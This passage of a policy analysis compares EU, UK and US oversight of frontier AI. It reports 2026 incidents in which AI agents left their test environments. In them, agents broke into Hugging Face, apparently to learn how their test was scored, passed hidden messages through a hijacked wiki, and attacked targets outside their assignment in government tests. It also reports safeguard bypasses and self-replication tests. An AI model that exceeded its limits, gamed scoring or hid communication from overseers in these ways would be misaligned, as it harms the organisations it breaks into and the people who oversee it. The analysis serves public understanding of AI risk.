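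However, self-interest would have led to nearly the same result. High-risk duties apply to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, while few European companies train models above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission might have made the same choices if it had wanted only to spare European business and resist American pressure in general. Mistral's request for a pause is evidence against that explanation, but Mistral is only one company. The Omnibus is good evidence that European officials were willing to accept some diplomatic friction to keep the systemic-risk rules, but weaker evidence that they did so because they feared catastrophe.

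The delay also slightly reduced protection against large disasters, because the postponed list of high-risk uses includes AI in critical infrastructure, where a failure could hurt many people.

### Britain renames its institute and refuses to sign

In February 2025 Britain appeared to retreat from safety. On 11 February it and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which about sixty countries and organisations had endorsed. Three days later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

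Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration isn't much evidence of a retreat into indifference about catastrophic risk. The declaration was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI and said much less about catastrophe than the Bletchley Declaration had. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. That explanation may have been convenient, since signing would have separated Britain from Washington just as Vance was attacking European regulation.

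The renaming had a similar result. When the institute began in 2023, its subjects included AI's effects on society, such as bias. In 2025 ministers dropped bias but kept weapons, cyberattacks and research into loss of control, though Kyle said the work itself wouldn't change. The new name probably made the institute easier to defend to an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, and the narrower remit focused it more on dangers that could kill large numbers of people.

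Like the EU, the UK gave up the subjects that angered the US government or burdened local business. It is therefore hard to tell whether British ministers protected the work on catastrophic risk because they feared a catastrophe or because nobody powerful had asked them to stop it.

### The missing British bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer words. More than two years later there is still no bill, and the government's September 2026 update on AI did not list one on frontier models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

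Ministers have mostly defended their approach by pointing to growth and trust. In a December 2025 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025), the minister talked about new AI growth zones and computing power for researchers, but he was answering an MP's question about growth, so his emphasis proves little. Narayan later told a committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it, and that people too often see safety and innovation as a trade-off. If he's right, a safety law should do fairly little harm to innovation, which makes the long wait for one more puzzling.

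Two parliamentary committees lost patience in autumn 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It had questioned the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about how machines far more capable than people might affect humanity, but much of its concern was human rights, so its support for a law doesn't depend on a fear of extinction.

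In November the Commons business and science committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, in *Guardrails for Growth*. Three of the ten weaknesses it found concern legal powers to obtain models, check developers' claims and stop unsafe releases, which AISI lacks. SCL lists the other seven:

- no definition of which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable;
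- too little control over training, testing, containment and a company's internal use of its models;
- no compulsory safety assessment before release;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses;
- too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall once released;
- unclear liability when AI causes harm;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

Former employees of AI companies told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the fear of losing money could discourage staff from raising concerns.

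The committee presented safety and prosperity as compatible. It calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt the technology faster if the law protected them and their customers. It also hoped to build an export industry in testing. These arguments may have been the best way to persuade a government that cares about growth, but they also make support for the bill an unreliable measure of how much anyone fears catastrophe.

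Ministers have so far put more effort into Burnham's proposed G20 agreement. The committee asked them to publish their aims for Britain's G20 presidency within three months, including an assessment of whether a treaty would work, but warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay protection at home. An agreement that every large economy has to accept takes longer than a British law, and ministers can much more easily blame others if it fails.

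The absence of a bill is weaker evidence of a government's priorities than a repeal, because governments fail to legislate for many ordinary reasons, including a crowded timetable and a change of prime minister. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, and other commentators credit the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from AISI's directors with changing his mind. Before then he may hardly have considered the trade-off. He has had a written warning from his own experts since 29 November, so leaving frontier models out of the next session's bills would be much stronger evidence of his priorities than the delay so far.

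## How the powers have been used

In 2026, AI agents from at least three leading developers got into other organisations' computers when they should have been confined to tests. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The largest incident became public in July, days before the EU's enforcement powers began, so regulators had a real failure of control to deal with.

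### The agents that left their tests

| Developer | What its agents did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts | Spring 2026 |
| OpenAI | Left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Gained access to the systems of three organisations | Disclosed 30 July 2026 |
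| Google | Gained access to the systems of three companies | Disclosed 18 September 2026 |

The wiki case comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and the RubyGems and Google cases come from Tech Policy Press' *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The list is incomplete because Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

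METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to find out how their test was scored. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a setup mistake caused Anthropic's incidents. The tests, which a partner company ran, gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

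Government testers had trouble too. In August 2026 AISI reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its own tests.

None of these incidents came close to causing mass harm, and an agent that gets out of a badly built test is very different from a system that nobody can shut down. They are still relevant to loss of control because the agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and the developers didn't always notice quickly. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

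### Brussels starts with questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to punish companies that don't answer. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies by then to have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk, written the necessary documents, and signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the office, had found its approach very cooperative until then.

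Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Besides asking about security, outside testing and monitoring, as Virkkunen described, the office pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data, according to Tech Policy Press. Those summaries mainly matter to copyright holders. By early October it had sent more than 30 requests, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

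The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The lack of a request is therefore weak evidence about whether officials were worried about a company. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules had already made companies hand over information, but he wouldn't give details, so outsiders can't judge how useful it was.

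Three months before the powers began, Christoph (2026) suggested a way to judge their first use in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office would find gaps before they became normal practice if it routinely questioned the Code's signatories, but would look purely reactive if it waited for a particular failure. The August requests were closer to routine questioning, although by then the Hugging Face attack had made it hard for the office to do nothing.

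The office also opened channels for employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing in confidence and for other businesses to complain about a model provider. These may turn out to be as useful as the requests, because an employee can report a problem that officials did not know to ask about.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before telling the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites a Euronews report. That report, Bertuzzi's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), was the first to describe an investigation of the two companies.

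The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so the plan could still change.

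Opening proceedings wouldn't establish that either company broke the law. A procedural regulation, in force since 10 August and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out the steps that may lead to a fine. The Commission gives the company its preliminary findings, lets it see the file, and considers its written reply.

Enforcing the AI Act could take a long time. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. If the AI Office worked at that pace, it would not decide on agents from the summer of 2026 until around the end of 2028, by which time there would be several newer generations.

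The Commission has also dealt with incidents it heard about late. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required about the RubyGems incident. OpenAI did file one about the German wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". The agents had been using the wiki in the spring, and OpenAI did not publicly confirm the incident until 5 September.

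In May the Commission still couldn't impose fines, so a company that kept quiet took very little legal risk. The RubyGems case is some evidence that the duty did not work well in the year when nobody could enforce it, but it isn't a fair test of how the duty works now.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The two companies would have a serious legal defence if the Commission opened proceedings, because the Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament say the current rules leave Europeans "unprotected" during that phase. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and would have little reason to look for gaps in it.

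Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Tech Policy Press that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, organised around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. The enforcement powers fit that description, since a model can be recalled only after it has been placed on the market.

The Commission rejects this view, though its officials have explained their own in different ways:

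- The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run.
- Regnier said the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.
- An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

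On the first view, a company must assess the danger before anything goes wrong, and the Commission can object to a carelessly built test even if no agent ever escapes it. On the last view, the law starts to apply when the agent gets out, which would let the Commission punish the company but give it no clear right to inspect the test beforehand. For an accident that does serious damage within hours, most of the law's value lies in the checks made beforehand.

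Article 55 gives some support to the broader reading because it mentions risks from development, and those words would have almost no effect if the research exemption covered everything before release. On the other hand, the exemption explicitly mentions testing, and legislators could have written an exception for tests that go badly wrong if they had wanted one.

Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research because the company wrongly judged the test safe to run. This fits Anthropic's case rather well, since the problem was the test's setup and not an unforeseen ability. But the argument depends on the Act covering internal research.

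The Commission may not need to win the whole argument. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face included Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already available in Europe, OpenAI would struggle to claim that it was still in development. Any company would have the same difficulty with a released model that it was still testing.

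OpenAI's technical report complicates this because the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally. Lawfare's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. The case for including this one is stronger if OpenAI used it in its work rather than only testing it.

Even a complete legal victory might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He would like regulators to specify the precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem. That would be more useful than a recall for the provider's next model.

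The Commission's willingness to argue for the broad reading is meaningful evidence about its motives, because it could have cited the exemption and avoided a dispute with Washington. But regulators tend to favour interpretations that give them more to regulate, and after such well-publicised break-ins the Commission would have looked foolish claiming that its new law did not cover them.

### Too few people, and late access

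Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ somewhat. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety. Stan counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an expansion by another 38 people at the end of July, yet The New Indian Express puts the total at about 125 in October. The counts may include different kinds of staff.

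If all 38 newcomers joined the 40 already working on safety, the office would have fewer than 80 people to supervise every frontier developer selling in Europe. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though it does not supervise any developers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio and Samwald, who helped to write the Code. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. This agenda suggests that officials are worried about more than consumer protection.

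The Commission's access to models has been slow. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and still couldn't say whether it would get to test it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that AISI was the only European authority to have tested the model directly. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its own cyber model unprompted. The New Indian Express says the EU tested Mythos after a months-long wait that followed American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

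The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends so much on their technology. Bloomberg likewise expects formal proceedings to increase tension with Trump. A fine might be better evidence of European priorities than the inquiry has been so far, because it would be more likely to harm the EU's interests in some other area.

### American prosecutions

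BIS has used its powers mainly against people who evade export controls. It can impose civil penalties itself, while the Justice Department brings criminal cases. The chip rules gave BIS no role in handling the agent incidents.

| Case | What the authorities allege or have established | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China. Officials stopped later shipments of 50 H200s and of ten supercomputers containing H100s. | Charges |
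| Texas, December 2025 | A company and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. | Guilty pleas |
| Super Micro Computer, March 2026 | The company's founder and two others smuggled servers with Nvidia chips, in a scheme worth $2.5 billion. | Charges |

The Florida case shows that even a small quantity of chips can lead to prosecution. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so 400 of them total about 2 million, a sixth of what a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. In the Texas case, $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips at roughly $30,000 each, seven times the number of H100s needed to reach the rental threshold.

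In the Super Micro case, the indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. According to Mint, prosecutors did not name the company in the indictment, and the company said it was cooperating. If the allegations are true, one group of sellers moved far more hardware than the other two cases combined, and did so for long enough to suggest that the risk of getting caught did little to deter them.

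The largest recent civil and criminal penalties involved technology other than AI chips. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that reached SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, through South Korea. Both cases fit the aim of holding back China's military and its chip industry. The charges didn't depend on whether anyone planned to train a dangerous model or on how good the buyer's safety team was.

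Prosecutions can deter future smuggling, but they can't recover chips that have already reached China. Most of the shipments in these cases took place in 2024 and 2025, and the buyers could have been training models for months before prosecutors filed charges.

### The subsidiaries that may not have needed to smuggle

Some Chinese companies may have bought advanced chips openly, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, before BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that such sales needed a licence. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) describes an anonymous paper that circulated in Washington before the guidance and warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

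One person in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through this gap in about a year. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large figure. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it by letter that it needed licences. If that is right, either the chips came from other sellers or the estimate is too high.

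The guidance told companies what the law required but did not ask data centres to stop using chips they already had. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC also no longer had to check as carefully whether a customer was a front for a Chinese company. The November rule later tightened the presumptions that foundries must apply.

A year of uncertainty about such a basic question was a serious mistake for a policy meant to limit China's computing power. The delay is weak evidence of whether the government was motivated by fear of catastrophe or by rivalry, since either motive would have been a reason to settle the question sooner.

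BIS has few people for work on this scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that in 2025 the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region where much of the suspected smuggling took place. Congress raised the bureau's budget for the 2026 financial year by nearly a quarter, to about $235 million, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

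The November rule is meant to make other governments do some of the policing. Mint reports that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, extra licensing requirements or a less favorable status under US export law. Such threats cost much less than inspectors, but they may annoy the countries whose customs officers' help BIS needs.

### What AISI's tests found

Before any of the agent incidents became public, AISI had evidence that models could break into networks. In April 2026 it published a test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with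 16 for the next-best model.

In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as a month earlier. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version is better. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The results are stronger evidence that a model can complete the whole attack than that the success rate has risen.

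The simulation was also easier than a real target. It had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-protected company. The July incidents are a rough check on this caveat, because they showed that some real organisations were protected poorly enough for a model to get in, at least for a while.

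AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra came closer to measuring behaviour. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other organisations rely on. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

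This kind of result is more worrying than a high score on a hacking test, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm without a malicious user. But the test used particular conditions, which could have made the unwanted attack unusually likely. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the findings became public on 28 September. OpenAI may well have known about them earlier, but its customers could not take them into account for more than three weeks.

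The institute's first report on trends, published in December 2025, covered the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In simplified, controlled tests of self-replication, the best success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute found no sign that models had been trying to spread on their own.

### Flaws that companies fixed

AISI's work has had its clearest practical benefit in safeguards. Its staff have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tested, but doing so has become harder. The 2025 report compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past the older model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the newer model's.

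Some of that improvement probably comes from the testing. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that in response it had changed the products, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters. Anthropic said one of AISI's findings had led it to redesign part of its system for blocking dangerous requests.

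These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive. Still, the reports describe specific flaws and specific changes, and none of the other authorities can yet cite results this concrete. They also show that a voluntary scheme works well for fixing filters. A flawed filter embarrasses the company and is usually easy to fix, so the company and AISI both want it fixed. AISI has no comparable record of persuading a company to abandon a profitable release.

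AISI has sometimes gained access to models late or not at all. In 2025 Google let AISI test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, according to Time magazine, although the company had promised at an international summit the year before to have its models tested for severe risks. The missing test of Mythos 5.1 and the 17-day interruption in September 2026 followed. By then AISI had seen far more than the EU's AI Office, but the gaps in its access included some of the newest models, whose dangers nobody yet knows.

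### What each could do about the incidents

The table assumes that the AI Act covers the incidents, which the companies may dispute.

| | EU AI Office | BIS, under the chip rules | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an account of what happened | Require | Nothing | Ask |
| Examine the model | Require | Nothing | Ask |
| Get the company to change its precautions | Request formally, and fine it for refusing | Nothing | Advise |
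| Keep the model off the market | Request formally, in the EU only | Nothing | Ask |

BIS had no power over the breakout because the agents could escape without any chip crossing a border. American export law can affect models in other ways, and export orders did delay Europe's test of Mythos. But an order that denies foreigners access to a model does not stop the model from escaping its test environment. The administration could block British and European testers from an American model before it had any rule about how the company should contain it.

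Comparing the EU with Britain is harder. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, both it and the Commission could only ask for access, because the Commission's power to demand it didn't begin until August 2026. AISI tested the model months before the EU did because of its experience and its relationships with the companies, and perhaps because of Britain's closeness to the United States. Its earlier access therefore doesn't show that the voluntary approach works better. A fair comparison would need a case in which a company refused both of them once the Commission's power was in force.

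None of the three had a reliable way to stop the agents before they attacked Hugging Face. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI could therefore have met the deadline and still told the AI Office nearly two weeks after the attack began.

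## Whether limiting compute would reduce the danger

Limiting computing power can make a catastrophe less likely only if dangerous models need a lot of it and governments can control who has it. Governments can control advanced chips fairly well for now, but it is much less certain that dangerous models will keep needing so many. Even if they do, keeping chips from one country could make developers elsewhere less careful.

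### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through compute. Their case rests on chips being easy for governments to detect, withhold and count, and on few firms making them.

A cluster of 20,000 H100s is hard to conceal because it draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Two customers can't use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. Nobody can cut off access to a published idea in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Nearly all the best chips come from TSMC, which depends on machines that only ASML makes. In 2022 data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 chips produced, so a government can regulate them without affecting phones or laptops.

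An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and finding the building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing.

Limits on chips have the most effect before a model exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model has spread, a government would have to watch very small clusters to stop people from using it.

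Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes a system in which states ban training above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres and let rivals verify that they comply. The American export controls are very different. The properties of chips that let Washington keep them from a Chinese company would also let it inspect an American one, so those properties aren't by themselves a reason to prefer export controls to monitoring at home.

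### How export controls could lower the risk

A lead over China could give careful American developers time to test their models. A company six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, while a company with no lead may feel it has to skip the tests. But the chip rules don't require anyone to spend the time on safety, and a lead can disappear if a rival steals the model's weights or the technical secrets behind them. *Against racing to AGI* raises the problem of theft, but acknowledges that better security, perhaps with AI's help, might prevent it.

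An American developer's most important competitor may also be another American developer, and controls on sales to China give OpenAI no extra time against Google. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. The best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between the first and tenth models equalled little more than four months of progress.

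Controls could also reduce the number of developers that reach a dangerous level. If each one has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 10% with two developers and about 23% with five. This argument is strongest if the controls permanently keep a developer below that level. If they only delay it, the benefit depends on whether safety methods improve in the meantime.

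Governments could also use access to chips as a bargaining asset. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give verifiable assurances could face looser restrictions. Advanced chips are hard to stockpile, so cutting off deliveries would soon affect a country that broke its promises. Sastry and colleagues describe a technical version, in which a chip would need a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews. This would let a seller enforce conditions after delivery, but a hacker who took over the licensing system could shut down many computers.

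The best argument that chip export controls protect against loss of control over AI is that the US could offer chips in exchange for safety tests, under an agreement that could cover how developers on both sides behave. That requires a government willing to make the trade, and Washington didn't make it when it allowed the H200 sales.

### How they could raise it

The opposing argument is that controls intensify a race, and that developers in a race take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the second claim mathematically.

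Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

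Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success and so the value of winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as:

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

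Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss export controls, but their formula can be applied to them. If a control doubles the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the control also doubles enmity, to 1, the chance goes back to 60%. In this model, controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster when they all know every team's capability, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capability can vary as much as safety, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, it is 50%.

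These percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one winner, caution always slows a team down, every team is equally hostile to the others, and no government can punish carelessness. In practice, some safety work helps a company sell its product. In later models reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

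*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that a greater danger doesn't discourage racing at all. If a catastrophe would hit a country no matter who caused it, the country's loss is the same whether it or its rival deploys first. Only the prize for winning then affects its decision. This holds only if the catastrophe is equally likely when one side waits. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the danger does give a country a reason not to race.

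This result can support arguments for or against withholding chips. It is a reason to avoid anything that makes the prize look more decisive, but it is also a reason to withhold chips, since a lack of hardware might stop a rival that fear would not. A penalty that falls only on the developer, such as legal liability, would still deter it.

*Against racing to AGI* disputes how much a country would gain by winning the race. In its example, each country gets 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it still gets 3, and the other gets 0. A country would then have no reason to race except the fear that the other will, and an agreement with good inspections could remove that fear. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that expects AI to bring military dominance would give the winner more than 3 points.

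Export controls could weaken cooperation by convincing China's government that the United States wants to hold China back regardless of what it does about safety. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues warn that a separate supply chain would reduce governments' ability to regulate AI through compute. The United States would then have lost its leverage, perhaps before the most dangerous models existed.

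Chip shortages might also push Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that controls may be speeding up Chinese progress this way. It also cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms. The Brookings argument is weaker than it looks, because every developer already has a strong reason to save compute. A Chinese laboratory with more chips could use the same efficient methods to train a larger model.

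The AI race could still get worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI competition hasn't reached the nuclear arms race's level of secrecy and technology controls.

Export controls don't address accidents in the United States and could make them more likely. When chips are scarce, American companies can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China, and may use them to train larger models sooner.

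### Training compute as a sign of danger

Compute thresholds, such as those in the EU and California, identify models that deserve closer attention without restricting access to chips. Their value therefore depends on how well training compute predicts danger.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor predictor of its danger. Small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many weights. Better data and training methods explain much of the improvement. Hooker adds that researchers have predicted poorly which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that no government has justified setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than some other number. The laws also give developers too much discretion in how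 they count operations.

The criticism about prediction is harder to answer than the comparison with BLOOM, which concerns the number of weights, only one factor in training compute. A regulator who can't tell what a model will do at 10^25 operations has no scientific reason to start checking at exactly that level. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* identifies Hooker as head of the company's research arm, and Cohere trains models itself, so it has an interest in where governments set the threshold.

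Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the thresholds are crude. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them simple but imprecise, and describes them as a way to select models for further checks. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat some large ones.

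That is a good argument for using compute as a first filter. A regulator who tests a harmless model wastes only some time and money. Assuming that every model below the threshold is safe would be a more serious mistake. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats capability-based thresholds as a supplement, and compute as one tool among many.

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. An office with a few dozen specialists could spend most of its time on models that are no longer near the frontier. Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts to cover a certain percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. That would control the number of models covered, but, like the EU's relative definition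 of high-impact capabilities, it could exempt an old model that was still dangerous.

### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the amount of compute that a developer needs for a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. If so, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take much less after three years:

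10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations

Hardware also gets cheaper, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training a model to the same ability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or about 59 over three years. Matching the result of a $100 million training run would then cost about $1.7 million.

Ho and colleagues estimate a faster rate. They write a model's ability as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each built with a single recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the three families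 gave very different values of *k*, so this factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1, which means no improvement, to 50.

Other estimates are even further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute, and estimates 60 times a year.

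The last column below applies these rates to the cluster of 12 million TPP described earlier, which would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
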